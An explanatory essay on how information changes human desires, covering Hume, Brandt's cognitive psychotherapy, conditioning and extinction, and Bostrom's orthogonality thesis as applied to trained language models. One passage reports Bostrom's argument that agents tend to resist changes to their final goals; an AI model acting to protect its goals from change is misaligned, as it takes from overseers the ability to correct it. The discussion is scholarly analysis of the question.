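# How information changes human desires and whether trained AI systems revise their goals in the same way

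## Desires, final goals and the two ways a fact can change them

New information changes what people want. Philosophers have argued since at least the eighteenth century about how much facts can change a desire, and about whether a desire that someone would lose on learning the facts is for that reason a poor one to act on. Artificial intelligence researchers now face the related question of whether learning more would change the goals a trained system pursues or only how it pursues them.

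*Irrational Desires* (Hubin, 1991) discusses a friend who knows little about finance and asks for advice on Megamotors, a firm whose stock is about to crash. She wants to own the stock only because she wants to make money in the stock market and believes the shares will do well. Once she stops believing that, she no longer wants the stock, but she still wants to make money and looks for another share.

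Now suppose a man wants fame for its own sake, then learns that this desire grew out of childhood neglect. Piper, in *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*, lists drives for recognition, power and wealth among the desires that early deprivation may produce. It is much less clear how this discovery will affect him, because he never thought of fame as a remedy for his childhood, so the news contradicts nothing he was relying on. His desire might still fade, but Piper doubts that such desires reliably do. A rich man who reflects on his early poverty may congratulate himself and want wealth more, and some of these desires may be too deeply rooted in a person's character to change.

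### Wanting as a means and wanting for its own sake

The investor's wish for the share is an instrumental desire, a desire for something as a means to something else. The man's wish for fame is an intrinsic desire, a desire for something for its own sake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) lists pleasure, the welfare of one's children, the success of a favourite team and the end of injustice as plausible objects of intrinsic desire. A desire can also be both, as when a father wants his child to do well for the child's sake and because he would sleep badly otherwise. Most actual wishes for fame are probably mixed in this way, and a fact about what fame brings could remove the instrumental part and leave the intrinsic one.

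Richard Brandt, an American moral philosopher, offered a test for telling the two apart. According to Sennett's *Brandt's Search for Rational Desires*, an intrinsic desire is one that would persist if the person put out of mind the thing's probable consequences and any other thoughts that are not part of the concept of the thing. The man can still want fame while ignoring everything it might lead to, but the investor no longer wants the share once she ignores what its price will do.

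This test applies to a desire as it is now, and the desire's history doesn't settle the result. Hubin imagines someone who has so often turned on a tap and enjoyed a cool drink that she now simply wants to turn on taps, whether or not she is thirsty. Her desire began alongside the desire for a drink and now persists without it. The wish for fame may have developed similarly, starting as a child's way of getting a parent's attention and continuing long after it stopped depending on the parent.

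Information can redirect action toward an unchanged end, as when the investor picks another company, or it can change the end itself, as it would if the man came to care less about being famous. Behavior alone is a poor guide to which has happened. If the man gives up acting because he has learned how many well-known actors have stalkers, he may want fame as much as ever but now be too afraid to pursue it, in which case he will return to acting once someone offers him protection. If he gives up acting because he has heard that politics makes people more famous, his end has not changed.

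### Hume on desire and reason

The classic account of what facts can do to a desire comes from the Scottish philosopher David Hume's *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40). In the section *Of liberty and necessity*, Hume counts desire among the "direct passions", the feelings that arise immediately from good or evil, pain or pleasure. In *Of the influencing motives of the will*, he argues that a passion does not represent anything. A belief is a kind of copy of how things are and is false when it fails to match them, but an angry man's passion no more refers to something beyond itself than his being thirsty or over five feet tall does. Hume concludes in the third book that passions cannot be true or false, because truth is agreement with the facts and passions can neither agree nor disagree with them.

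Hume allows only two senses in which a desire can be called unreasonable. It may rest on a belief in something that does not exist, as in Hubin's example of wanting to wear a garlic necklace for fear of vampires. Or it may lead a person to choose means that will not achieve the end. Even in these cases, Hume adds, the fault strictly speaking lies in the judgment and not in the desire. Where neither mistake is present, he thinks the understanding gives no basis for criticizing the desire, so he concludes that a man who would rather see the whole world destroyed than have his finger scratched violates no rule of reason.

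Hume expects a desire based on a mistake to end as soon as the person sees the mistake. He may long for a fruit because he thinks it is delicious, but "whenever you convince me of my mistake, my longing ceases". The investor's desire ends in the same way, and Hume's account explains it well.

Hume's account explains much less about the wish for fame. The wish does not depend on a false belief, and the man has not chosen the wrong means to it, so the news about his childhood has no error to correct. Hume's argument still allows the wish to change. He holds that only a contrary impulse can oppose a passion, so he could say that the news causes grief or embarrassment, which then opposes the wish. That would explain why the man behaves differently while the grief lasts, but not why the wish itself might fade and still be gone after the grief has passed. Explaining that requires a theory of how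 intrinsic desires come and go, which the argument that desires are neither true nor false does not contain.

Hubin, who defends a view close to Hume's, thinks the argument is defective because it assumes that calling something irrational is always a claim about its likely truth. A gambler who cares only about winning may know that each spin of a wheel is independent of the last and still bet as if the spins were connected. He has no false belief, but his betting is irrational, so an action can be contrary to reason without representing anything. Hubin still accepts Hume's conclusion about ends, because the gambler's failure is that his bets serve his aim badly, which gives no ground for criticising the aim.

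The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a fairly uncontroversial account of how instrumental desires arise. A person who wants one thing, and comes to believe that a second would make it more likely, will tend to want the second too, and more strongly the more useful it seems. The origin of intrinsic desires is disputed. Some may be innate, such as those for food and gentle touch, but nobody is born wanting a particular hockey team to win. The philosopher Michael Smith proposed that reasoning can produce new intrinsic desires. On his view, someone who believes that they would want to give to the poor if they were rational will tend to start wanting to give for its own sake. But it is hard to tell whether that new desire is intrinsic or just one way of satisfying an older desire to be rational or moral.

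Another philosopher, Timothy Schroeder, explains how desires form without appealing to rationality. He proposes that a small child wants a full stomach and a dry bottom, and its mother's presence regularly comes before both. Through that repeated association, the child comes to want her presence for its own sake, whether or not it has noticed the connection. If ordinary learning of this sort can create a final goal without any argument, perhaps further learning can remove one without any refutation. Brandt's account of rational desire depends on something like this being true. On that account, a desire is rational if it would survive repeated and vivid confrontation with the relevant facts.

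### Final goals and the orthogonality thesis

Writers on artificial intelligence usually speak of goals where philosophers of mind speak of desires. A final goal is what an agent, human or artificial, pursues for its own sake, so it is the counterpart of an intrinsic desire. The best-known claim about final goals is the orthogonality thesis, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) states in *The Superintelligent Will*. He pictures intelligence and final goals as two axes at right angles, with every point on the graph representing a possible agent. He writes that "more or less any level of intelligence" could in principle go with "more or less any final goal". An extremely able agent might care only about counting the grains of sand on the Philippine island of Boracay, or working out further digits of pi.

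Bostrom uses "intelligence" for something like instrumental rationality, meaning skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends. He does not mean wisdom, or a grasp of what is worth wanting. He illustrates the difference with the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pains and pleasures in the normal way, except that he is indifferent to any that will fall on a future Tuesday. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over a slight ache on Wednesday. Parfit thinks this indifference is irrational. Bostrom takes no side, because the man could still plan superbly and the thesis is only about planning. He responds in the same way to people who believe that some moral truths motivate anyone who fully understands them. An agent might reason flawlessly about means but lack whatever faculty it takes to understand such truths.

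The thesis is also a claim about what is logically possible. Bostrom says it does not follow that engineers could easily give a very intelligent system any final goal they liked. He also allows a few exceptions. A very simple system may be unable to have complicated motives, and a mind that urgently wants to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

Hume's separation of belief from motive helps Bostrom answer the objection that a sufficiently intelligent agent would acquire certain beliefs, which would then give it certain motives. But Bostrom's thesis does not depend on Hume being right. Even if some beliefs can motivate by themselves, an agent might have standing desires strong enough to override them, or might be highly intelligent without ever acquiring those beliefs.

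That objection concerns knowledge adding motives. Knowledge might also remove ends, which is how the case of the man who wants fame bears on the thesis. If learning certain facts reliably removed certain ends, very knowledgeable agents would lack those ends. Highly intelligent agents will tend to become knowledgeable because, as Bostrom argues, many kinds of information are useful for almost any goal. Some points on his graph would then be empty, or agents would occupy them only briefly.

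How seriously this challenges the thesis depends on how general the effect is. If learning facts removes certain final goals only in creatures with human brains, the thesis still holds, because it covers every possible agent, and extending the result from human learning to all agents would need a separate argument. The thesis would also hold if the effect occurred only in the kinds of system that people actually build, but the effect would still matter a good deal for predicting what those systems will do as they learn more.

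Bostrom expects most agents to resist changes to their final goals. An agent is more likely to achieve its present final goal if it still has that goal in the future, so it has a reason now to stop anyone from changing it. He applies this only to final goals, since an intelligent agent will routinely revise its subgoals as it gets new information. But an agent with a reason to protect a final goal may still fail to protect it. The man who wants fame might avoid a therapist for fear of losing his ambition, but he had no chance to avoid what his sister told him. People also sometimes accept a change they foresee. Bostrom's example is someone who doesn't care much for children but decides to have one, correctly predicting that they will come to value their child for its own sake.

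### How language models learn

Researchers can test some of this on language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A language model is a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Developers first train it to predict text. The model receives a passage and assigns probabilities to what might come next, and an automatic procedure then adjusts the weights slightly to make the actual continuation more probable. After trillions of words, the weights hold a great deal of information about the world.

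Developers then fine-tune the model by training it further, often on a much smaller set of examples, such as questions paired with the sort of answer they want. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task and its attempts are scored, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The scores may come from a human rater, another model or a simple check on whether a program runs. All of these stages adjust the same weights, and nothing marks a weight as part of what the model knows rather than what it pursues.

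Once a model is in use, its weights usually stay fixed, but its output also depends on the context, which is the text it is given during use. A fact can therefore reach a model through either training or the context. A fact in the context normally stops influencing the model when the conversation ends, unless someone supplies the text again. People have no close equivalent to this, since the man who hears about his childhood stores the news in the same brain that holds his wish for fame.

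A trained AI system has a goal, in the sense used here, if it brings about some result across varied circumstances and tries another way when the first one fails. This behavioural definition leaves open whether models have experiences or anything resembling wanting.

The distinction between redirecting action and changing an end also applies to AI systems, where the two are also hard to tell apart. Suppose a model that writes software is trying to get its code to pass a set of tests. If it learns that one method no longer works and switches to another, its goal is the same. If some fact leads it to stop trying to pass the tests even when an easy method is available, its goal may have changed, but it may also just expect a penalty for passing them. In Brandt's test, a person sets such consequences aside in thought. An experimenter cannot rely on a model to do that when asked, and has to create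 situations without the penalty and see whether the model tries to pass the tests again.

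## Brandt's cognitive psychotherapy and what it counts as a rational desire

Richard Brandt (1910–1997) was a utilitarian who spent the later part of his career at the University of Michigan. He set out his account of rational desire in "Rational Desires" (1970), his presidential address to a division of the American Philosophical Association, and expanded it in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979). He agreed with Hume that beliefs alone never move anyone to act. In a line that Sennett quotes, he says that what a person does "is always a function of his desires at the time". But he thought that facts could count against a desire in more cases than Hume allowed. He proposed that a fact counts against a desire, even one that involves no mistaken judgment, if the desire would fade once the person had properly taken the fact in.

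### Rational and irrational desires

Brandt usually writes of "valences", which include both desires and aversions. An aversion can be intrinsic too, as when someone recoils from snakes even after setting aside anything a snake might do. Brandt's definitions concern intrinsic valences, and Sennett finds him unclear about why. Sennett guesses that they are the hard case, since hardly anyone doubts that facts can change an instrumental desire.

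In the 1970 paper, a person's intrinsic desire is irrational if it would not survive "in the presence of vivid awareness of knowable propositions", and rational otherwise. Brandt intends "rational" as only faint praise. If a man's wish for fame passes the test, he is not making a mistake, but neither is a neighbor who doesn't care about fame. Because the definitions leave no third category, a taste for pistachio ice cream that no fact would strengthen or weaken counts as rational by default.

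The 1979 book defines a rational desire slightly differently, as one that would "survive or be produced by" cognitive psychotherapy. The words "be produced by" extend the definition to desires a person does not yet have. Hubin imagines a woman who has no wish to skydive but would acquire one if she fully appreciated how much pleasure it would give her. On the 1979 definition, a desire to skydive would be rational for her, even if she never hears of skydiving.

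Both versions are about what would happen if a person confronted the facts. A desire can be rational or irrational even if the person never goes through the procedure, just as a glass can be fragile even if nobody ever drops it.

### The procedure

Brandt defines cognitive psychotherapy as the process of confronting desires with relevant information by representing that information repeatedly, in an ideally vivid way and at an appropriate time. Despite the name, he does not mean the clinical treatments now known as cognitive therapy. A person could in principle do it alone, by reflecting.

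The information must be available, which for Brandt means that it belongs to the accepted science of the person's day, is supported by public evidence, or is a principle of logic. The person need not have come across it already. According to MIT OpenCourseWare's *Goodness and Rational Desire* (2008), a set of course notes on the theory, it includes anything that the scientific theories and methods of the time could in principle tell the person. Whether a desire is rational therefore depends on the date. A love of smoking that would have survived everything known in 1900 was rational then, even if it would fade in a smoker who took in the later evidence on lung cancer. The notes question why Brandt counts only what science has established instead of all truths. One reason may be that nobody can use an undiscovered fact to criticize a desire.

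Brandt wants to define relevance without any judgment of value, so he counts information as relevant to a desire if awareness of it would affect the desire. In the chapter *Brandt's Instrumentalism*, Piper objects that this is circular, because Brandt identifies relevant information by its effect on desires and then expects it to affect them because it is relevant. The circularity seems fairly harmless to the definition. It means that the word "relevant" excludes nothing, so the test amounts to exposing a person to all available information and seeing which desires remain.

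Piper's more troublesome point is that Brandt's definition limits how an onlooker can criticize a desire. Suppose she wants to drink herself into oblivion, and nothing she reads in *The New England Journal of Medicine* about liver damage changes that desire. By Brandt's definition, the findings are then irrelevant to whether the desire is rational, so nobody can accuse her of ignoring something relevant to it. If she also wants to live, the findings could still give her a reason not to drink, but that reason would come from her desire to live.

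Sennett points out that appreciating a fact does not normally depend on repetition, vividness or timing. A person who hears once that the bank closes at five, for example, knows it from then on. Sennett finds it arbitrary that Brandt keeps these conditions while discarding other aids to therapy. But Brandt has a reason to keep them, since he thinks people acquire most of their desires by conditioning. In this kind of learning, a response to one thing changes because that thing has been paired with another. Such responses tend to weaken gradually, so a single reminder may do very little to change a desire.

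According to MIT OpenCourseWare, for information to be ideally vivid, the person must be alert, take it in with plenty of detail and have no doubt that it is true. A smoker who pictures in detail being too breathless to climb the stairs comes closer to this than one who half-listens to a mortality statistic. The timing presumably matters because the person has to have the fact in mind together with the thing desired. Thinking about breathlessness while reaching for a cigarette should do more to weaken the desire to smoke than thinking about it while doing something unrelated.

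### What the procedure leaves out

Brandt took the idea from research on psychotherapy. Many treatments that change people's behavior involve confronting them with facts about what they want and where it leads, and he inferred that the facts cause part of the change. He kept the facts and excluded four other influences: the prestige of another person, evaluative language, reward or punishment from outside, and artificially induced feelings such as relaxation. So a doctor may not use the smoker's reverence for her to make him stop. Nobody may call smoking a filthy habit, pay him for each day without a cigarette, or put him into a relaxing trance before telling him about his lungs.

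Brandt excludes them, Sennett explains, because each can bring someone's values into the process. A smoker who stops wanting cigarettes because his doctor disapproves may have absorbed the doctor's values without learning anything about smoking. This matters because Brandt wants to use rational desire to explain what it is for something to be good. If the procedure could include telling people that certain things are good, the explanation would be circular. In later work he required generally that justification in ethics rest on facts and logic alone.

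Piper thinks Brandt's procedure still reflects some values, because it favors thought over intuition and emotion, and analysis and self-scrutiny over spontaneity. She does not criticize him for this, because she thinks any rational discussion requires valuing thought, analysis and self-scrutiny to that degree.

The evidence is a more serious problem. Sennett notes that many of the treatments combine facts with elements that Brandt excludes from cognitive psychotherapy. Some therapists relax their patients first, hypothesizing that relaxed people are more receptive to information about what they desire. If that is right, the success of these treatments does not show that facts alone would work. Brandt also infers from a change in behavior that the underlying desires have changed, but a patient may stop drinking out of fear of liver disease and still crave alcohol as much as before.

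### Four kinds of mistaken desire

Brandt describes four common ways a desire can be mistaken. The simplest is that it depends on a false belief. Piper gives the example of someone who wants to be a stockbroker because he thinks it will satisfy his parents' wish for him to be financially secure for life. He then discovers that they care more about his happiness and do not think he has to be rich to be happy.

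This looks like an instrumental desire, which should end the way the investor's wish for Megamotors shares did. But an intrinsic desire could have the same fault. Suppose he has daydreamed about the career for ten years, always picturing his parents' relief along with it, and the job now attracts him even when he isn't thinking about them. The false belief is no longer his reason for wanting the job, but it still explains how the job became attractive, and in this sense the desire "rests on" the belief. Telling him the truth once may change nothing, since he no longer wants the job to please anyone. Brandt expects the attraction to wear off if the son keeps the truth in mind whenever he thinks of the job, because the thought will no longer bring with it the picture of his parents' relief.

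In other cases the person may never have held a false belief. Piper imagines a baby who associates being nurtured with the taste of condensed milk and grows into an adult who craves condensed milk to the exclusion of friendship and other sources of comfort. She also describes children who learn to connect play with their parents' disapproval and become joyless adults, averse to relaxation and humor. On her reading of Brandt, the craving is irrational because it "mistakenly assumes" that nurture and condensed milk always go together, and the aversion is irrational because it presupposes that play generally leads to punishment.

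That wording should not be taken too literally. The adult who craves condensed milk would probably agree that friends are comforting too. Her beliefs are accurate, but she craves milk as if she thought it were the only comfort. Brandt can therefore accept Hume's point that a desire represents nothing and cannot be false. He needs only the causal claim that her craving would weaken if she vividly recalled how friendship differs from condensed milk, and how much of the comfort came from the person holding the bottle.

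A second kind of mistaken desire comes from advertising or the surrounding culture, without any experience of the thing itself. A third comes from generalizing from untypical examples, as when someone bitten by one dog becomes averse to all dogs. The last kind is a desire exaggerated by severe early deprivation. Almost everyone wants some money, but a man who grew up poor may go on accumulating it long after he has more than he could use. The facts he has to face are that his poverty is over and that more money will not change what happened.

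A suspicious origin does not make a desire irrational under Brandt's definition. Someone may come to love the sea by reading novels and still love it after twenty years as a sailor. The four kinds indicate which desires the facts are likely to change, but whether a given desire is irrational depends on whether it would survive them.

### A dislike of plumbing

Piper's example of a desire or aversion taken from the culture is the dislike of a low-prestige occupation that might be quite satisfying. Suppose Anna, the daughter of two lawyers, dislikes the idea of becoming a plumber. Her parents never told her not to become one, but they used to pull a face when they mentioned a cousin who fitted bathrooms.

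To find out whether her aversion is intrinsic, Anna imagines being a plumber while ignoring the probable consequences, including the pay, her parents' disappointment and what her friends would think. If the idea now seems pleasant, her aversion was only instrumental, and she needs to know how her parents and friends would really react. If she still recoils, the aversion is at least partly intrinsic.

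Anna next collects the available information, such as what plumbers earn, how they spend an ordinary day, how much of the work is solving problems and how much is lifting boilers, and whether plumbers say they like the job. She can also consider where her dislike came from. Neither of her parents had ever done the work or known much about it, and the faces they pulled had more to do with the cousin's social standing than with the work itself. None of this refutes her aversion, because she had no particular theory about plumbing for it to disprove.

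Then she brings these facts to mind vividly, when she is alert, and again each time the thought of the trade makes her recoil. The information must not come from an uncle she idolizes, and no one may praise plumbing as honest work or offer her money to consider an apprenticeship. She also has to separate the job from things she has confused with it, such as low standing or her father's expression. Psychologists call this discrimination, and Piper considers it the way of unlearning desires that matters most to Brandt's argument.

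If the aversion would disappear after enough of this, it is irrational. That doesn't mean Anna ought to want to be a plumber, since she might only become indifferent to the idea. If the facts instead produced a positive interest, that would be a rational desire. If the aversion would survive, it is rational. For example, Anna may dislike crawling through cramped, wet spaces, which she has tried and hated, and the facts about plumbing may only confirm that the job involves a lot of it.

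This result applies only to Anna. Her brother might have learned the same dislike at the same dinner table and still have it after cognitive psychotherapy, in which case his aversion is rational and hers is not. Piper emphasizes that, on Brandt's theory, whether a desire is rational depends only on whether it survives in the particular person, whatever it is a desire for. Facts do not help people recognize which desires are rational on some independent ground, as an education in music might help someone recognize the better of two symphonies.

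### Desires that nothing would shift

The case of Anna's brother leads to a consequence that Brandt calls surprising. Some desires and dispositions to enjoy things may have been learned so firmly and so early that they resist every attempt to extinguish them, and Brandt writes that "By my definition these qualify as rational". Sennett thinks this should have worried Brandt more. A compulsive eater may know exactly what the eating is doing to his body, and an alcoholic may go on drinking after losing a job, a family and every friend. If no amount of reflection would reduce their cravings, the cravings are rational by Brandt's definition. Brandt could say that these people have not fully appreciated the facts, but Sennett replies that without independent evidence this is either speculation or circular reasoning.

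This consequence is also hard to reconcile with Brandt's fourth kind of mistake. Severe deprivation in childhood is supposed to make a desire suspect, but severe early experiences are the ones likely to leave desires that nothing can change, so a worse childhood may make a desire more likely to pass the test. Reflection might reduce a mild excess of ambition that neglect left in the man, which would make the excess irrational. But if neglect left him with a need for fame that he could never lose, that need would be rational.

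### Christmas carols

Brandt also faced the opposite worry, that his test would count too many desires as irrational. Many people love Christmas carols because they first heard them as children, among presents and good food. According to the theory of extinction, repeatedly reminding themselves that carols are different from presents might weaken that love a little, just as reminding Anna that plumbing is different from low status weakens her dislike. Brandt saw that the same could be true of "affection for one's mother" and even of the desire for one's own happiness. If a desire were irrational whenever reflection could conceivably weaken it according to the theory, nearly every learned desire would be irrational.

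Brandt restricts the definition to "keep some touch with reality". He counts a desire as irrational "only to the extent that repeated self-stimulations would actually diminish it", where self-stimulation means bringing the relevant thoughts to mind. The love of carols is not irrational as long as repeating those thoughts would not reduce it.

Piper objects that Brandt fails to distinguish desires that would conceivably fade from desires that would actually fade. She argues that both descriptions concern only what we can conceive, because "would" already describes an imagined situation in which the person goes through the procedure. The distinction would have been clear if Brandt had written that a desire is irrational if reflection *will* actually diminish it, but then he would have had to wait and see what happened to each desire before saying whether it was rational. He needs to be able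 to say so in advance, because he goes on to argue that benevolent desires are rational.

The logical part of this objection seems too strong. A sugar lump would dissolve in tea and a steel spoon would not. This difference is real even if nobody makes any tea, and imagining the spoon dissolving doesn't change it. Similarly, there may be a fact about whether a person's love of carols would fade, which depends on how her mind works and not on what anyone can conceive.

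Piper's objection about knowledge is stronger. We know about sugar because people have often put it in tea, but hardly anyone has spent months vividly reminding themselves that carols are not presents. Without such trials, Brandt has to rely on the general theory of how people learn and unlearn desires, and that theory is what suggested that a liking for carols might fade. He can't use it to predict that Anna's dislike would fade and then ignore it for carols, unless he can point to some difference between them. There may be one, since carols are pleasant to sing and each Christmas renews the old association, while Anna has had no good or bad experiences as a plumber. But this is a guess about psychology that would need testing.

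The phrase "only to the extent" also makes irrationality a matter of degree. If reflection would reduce someone's love of carols by a tenth, only that tenth would be irrational. This fits desires that come from deprivation, where the excess is the problem, but it fits less well with the original definitions, on which a desire as a whole either survives or does not.

### Rational action and the meaning of "good"

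Brandt uses his account of desire to distinguish two grades of rational action. An action is rational "to a first approximation", as Hubin summarizes it, if the person would have done it with their actual desires and the best possible beliefs and awareness of the facts. It is fully rational if all the desires behind it are also rational. Buying Megamotors shares is not rational even to a first approximation, because a well-informed investor with the same wish for money would buy something else. Suppose Anna turns down a plumbing apprenticeship purely because she dislikes the idea. A perfectly informed person with the same dislike might do the same, so her refusal is rational to a first approximation. But it is not fully rational if cognitive psychotherapy would remove the dislike and she would have accepted without it.

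Brandt also distinguishes objectively rational actions from subjectively rational ones. Piper explains that an objectively rational action takes account of all the relevant information available, while a subjectively rational one takes account of the beliefs that the person's own evidence supports. An investor who bought shares just before a crash could be subjectively rational if they had researched carefully and had no way of knowing the crash was coming.

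The distinction between desires and actions makes the result about the compulsive eater less troubling, because even if his craving is rational, it doesn't follow that he should eat. He may also want to be healthy and to see his children grow up, and these desires may be rational too. His fully rational choice would depend on all these desires together. But the craving still counts in favor of eating, and Brandt's theory gives no reason to exclude it.

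Brandt's most ambitious proposal is that philosophers replace "good" with "rationally desired", and understand "the best thing to do" as "the rational thing to do". He calls this a reforming definition. It proposes a new meaning for "good" rather than reporting what people already mean by it, so it is no objection that most people have never heard of cognitive psychotherapy. On this view, what is good for a person is the satisfaction of that person's rational desires. This is a full-information theory, which defines a person's good by what that person would want if fully informed. Fame would be good for the man if he would want it for its own sake after confronting the facts, including those about his childhood. It might not be good for someone else, whose rational desires could be different.

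Brandt defends the replacement with two claims, which Sennett quotes. The first is that, in the uses that have mattered to philosophy, any identifiable point made with "good" can be made as well by a sentence about rational desire without a value word. The second is that talk of rational desire can express things that "good" cannot, because "good" is not flexible enough for all the questions people want to ask about desires. For example, someone can doubt whether Anna's aversion would survive better information without first deciding whether plumbing is a good occupation.

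Brandt admits that his claim about what "good" can express is a large one, and he supports it with only two examples. Sennett suspects that the claim depends too heavily on the phrase "identifiable point". If a point is identifiable only when descriptive language can express it, the claim is true but trivial. If the phrase covers any point that contributes to the meaning of "good", Brandt has to answer the philosopher R. M. Hare, who argued that moral words have a prescriptive meaning as well as a descriptive one. On Hare's view, to call something good is partly to recommend it, and a person who reports what would happen to someone's desires under certain conditions is not thereby recommending anything.

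As Piper describes it, Brandt answers that calling an action rational both describes and recommends it. This gives the replacement the practical force of the word it replaces. But the recommendation cannot come from the description alone. A doctor can report that a patient's craving would survive a month of vivid reflection without advising the patient to satisfy it. Brandt still has to explain why a person who learns that a desire would survive reflection on the facts should take that as a reason to act on it.

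Brandt also knew that his project depended on psychology that might be wrong. In a passage Sennett quotes, he promised to state the psychological generalizations he relied on and, where possible, to give the evidence for them. If they later needed modification, he hoped other philosophers could apply his method to newer theories.

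## How conditioning builds a desire and what extinction leaves behind

Brandt believed that conditioning had produced dislikes such as Anna's and that thinking about the facts could undo its effects. He had particular mechanisms in mind for both processes.

*Brandt's Instrumentalism* describes the ways of acquiring a desire that Brandt recognized. In classical conditioning, something neutral happens together with something innately pleasant or unpleasant, and the person comes to respond to the neutral thing in much the same way. The craving for condensed milk began like this. In what Brandt called direct conditioning, the thought of something pleasant repeatedly coincides with an unpleasant experience, and the person begins to avoid the thing. This would account for the children who came to dislike play. Both processes depend on two things occurring close together, and the person need not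 draw any conclusion about them. The woman in Hubin's example, who wants to turn on taps whether or not she is thirsty, acquired her desire in this way.

Brandt added a principle of stimulus generalization. Someone who has learned to like one thing will also like similar things, and the more similar they are, the more they will like them. Without this principle, conditioning would explain few adult desires, since people often want things they have never encountered in exactly that form. Anna's parents pulled a face about only one cousin who fitted bathrooms, but she dislikes the whole trade and might also dislike roofing, though less strongly.

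Psychologists were changing their picture of conditioning while Brandt worked. In 1988 the American psychologist Robert Rescorla argued that an animal learns how the events around it are related. He complained that many of his colleagues still described conditioning as one stimulus coming to evoke another's response because the two had occurred together, which he considered inadequate. Suppose a bell often rings before a dog's meals, but food is just as likely to arrive when the bell has been silent. On Rescorla's account, the dog should learn little about the bell, because it doesn't help predict food even though the two have often occurred together. This mostly supports Brandt, because if animals already learn how events are related through conditioning, it is less surprising that information could alter a conditioned desire.

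### Three ways to weaken a learned desire

Brandt thought that people lose learned desires through inhibition, counterconditioning and discrimination. *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I* explains that in inhibition, the cue keeps appearing without the outcome that used to accompany it, and the response to the cue gradually fades. Psychologists call this decline extinction. A dog that salivates at a bell will salivate less and less if the bell keeps ringing and no food comes.

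The adult who craves condensed milk is a puzzle for this idea. She has presumably eaten it thousands of times with nobody holding her, which is far more extinction than any laboratory animal gets. Perhaps she still craves it because the sugar keeps rewarding her. Whatever the reason, Brandt's account requires reflection to extinguish a craving that all that eating did not.

Counterconditioning pairs the cue with an outcome of the opposite kind. For example, a clinic might give a smoker a drug that makes cigarettes nauseating. Brandt's cognitive psychotherapy excludes such outside rewards and punishments. But the smoker may still picture, each time he reaches for the packet, the breathlessness that smoking really causes, so that an unpleasant thought accompanies the pleasant one.

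Discrimination works against generalization. Anna used it when she separated a plumber's work from her father's expression. The woman with the condensed milk may never have tried it, no matter how often she has eaten the milk alone.

### Thoughts in place of experiences

In a conditioning experiment, the dog actually hears the bell and gets food or goes without, while Anna only imagines things from her chair. Brandt assumes that a sufficiently vivid thought can substitute for an encounter, so that picturing a contented plumber has some of the effect of meeting one. In *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*, Piper doubts that Brandt developed this idea of "verbal self-stimulation" far enough to make it convincing. She thinks he needed to explain how verbal information combines with emotion, desire and memory, and she suggests a condition like Aristotle's, that the person know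 both the universal and the particular. For example, a smoker may know that smoking damages lungs but never quite apply this to the cigarette in his hand.

Research on fear gives Brandt some support. Carpenter, Pinaire and Hofmann (2019), in *From Extinction Learning to Anxiety Treatment*, describe experiments in which people responded fearfully to a harmless stimulus merely because an experimenter had told them that something unpleasant would probably follow. They also report that only 18 to 57.5 percent of people with specific phobias, depending on the study, can recall a direct experience that caused the phobia. Some of the others have probably forgotten such an experience, but some may have learned the fear from what they saw or heard, or from dwelling on the danger.

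Thoughts may be able to reduce fear too. Carpenter and colleagues count exposure therapy among the most effective treatments for anxiety disorders. Patients repeatedly confront what they fear and find that the harm they expect does not follow. Sometimes they confront a memory, which they can do only by thinking about it.

In 2010, the psychologist Carey Morewedge and two colleagues reported that people who imagine eating a food then eat less of it. Thinking alone can apparently reduce an appetite, as Brandt supposed. The cause is less likely to be extinction than habituation, the dulling of a response to something encountered repeatedly, because extinction requires the cue without its reward, and people who imagine eating also imagine the reward. Therapists deliberately use habituation with patients who fear that blasphemous thoughts will send them to hell. No experience in this life could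 disprove that belief, but repeatedly picturing damnation can make the image less frightening.

Habituation is a problem for Brandt because his procedure requires repetition. A man who pictures himself receiving an ovation for the hundredth time may want fame less because the scene now bores him. His desire would then fail Brandt's test even though no fact had counted against it. To find out whether facts had made the difference, an experimenter would have to compare him with someone who repeatedly imagined equally vivid scenes of fame without learning anything about it.

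### The Rescorla–Wagner rule

In 1972 Rescorla and his colleague Allan Wagner proposed a rule that describes conditioning one trial at a time:

change in V = αβ(λ − V)

V is the strength of the association between a cue and an outcome, and the higher it is, the more strongly the learner responds to the cue. λ (lambda) is the highest V that the outcome on this trial can support, usually 1 if the outcome occurs and 0 if it does not. The prediction error, λ − V, is how far the outcome departs from what the learner expected. α (alpha) is how noticeable the cue is, and β (beta) is how readily this outcome produces learning. Both lie between 0 and 1, and their product is the fraction of the error that the learner corrects on each trial.

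Suppose αβ is 0.3 and a new cue starts with V at 0. If the outcome follows the cue every time, V rises to 0.30, then 0.51, then 0.66. It keeps approaching 1 in shrinking steps because each trial surprises the learner less than the last.

For extinction, V starts at 1 and λ is 0. The first trial changes V by 0.3 × (0 − 1), or −0.30, which leaves it at 0.70. The second changes it by 0.3 × (0 − 0.70), or −0.21, which leaves 0.49, and the third leaves 0.34. Each trial leaves V at 70 percent of its previous value, so after ten trials V is 0.7¹⁰, or about 0.03.

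The rule helps explain why Brandt insists on vividness and repetition. If a vivid thought is more noticeable than a faint one, it has a higher α. Suppose a half-hearted thought reduces αβ to 0.05. V would then still be about 0.60 after ten repetitions and would take about seventy to fall to 0.03.

The rule also implies that extinction is unlearning, an idea that researchers now widely reject, according to *The computational nature of memory modification* (Gershman, Monfils and colleagues, 2017). V is the only thing the rule stores about the cue. Once V has fallen to 0.03, nothing in the equation records that it was ever 1, so a learner whose response has faded is in the same state as one who never learned much. If this were right, it would suit Brandt well, because Anna's dislike would be gone once the facts had reduced it to nothing, and the question of whether it had survived would have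 one answer.

### Responses that come back

Extinction seems to inhibit the original memory without erasing it. Quirk and Mueller (2008) trace the evidence for this to the Russian physiologist Ivan Pavlov, who observed that an extinguished response recovers with time. His *Conditioned Reflexes* appeared in English in 1927, more than fifty years before Brandt's book. The simple rule cannot explain the recovery Pavlov observed, because V changes only during a trial and the response recovers without one.

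Psychologists call this effect spontaneous recovery. Carpenter and colleagues illustrate it with a patient who has overcome her fear of public speaking and gives a speech calmly. Months later, after giving no other speeches, she faces the same audience and is afraid again.

Her fear could also return through reinstatement, which happens when the original unpleasant outcome occurs again. If her classmates laugh at her, she may become afraid of speaking in general again. In the laboratory, if an experimenter shocks an animal after extinction without playing the tone first, the animal starts responding to the tone again.

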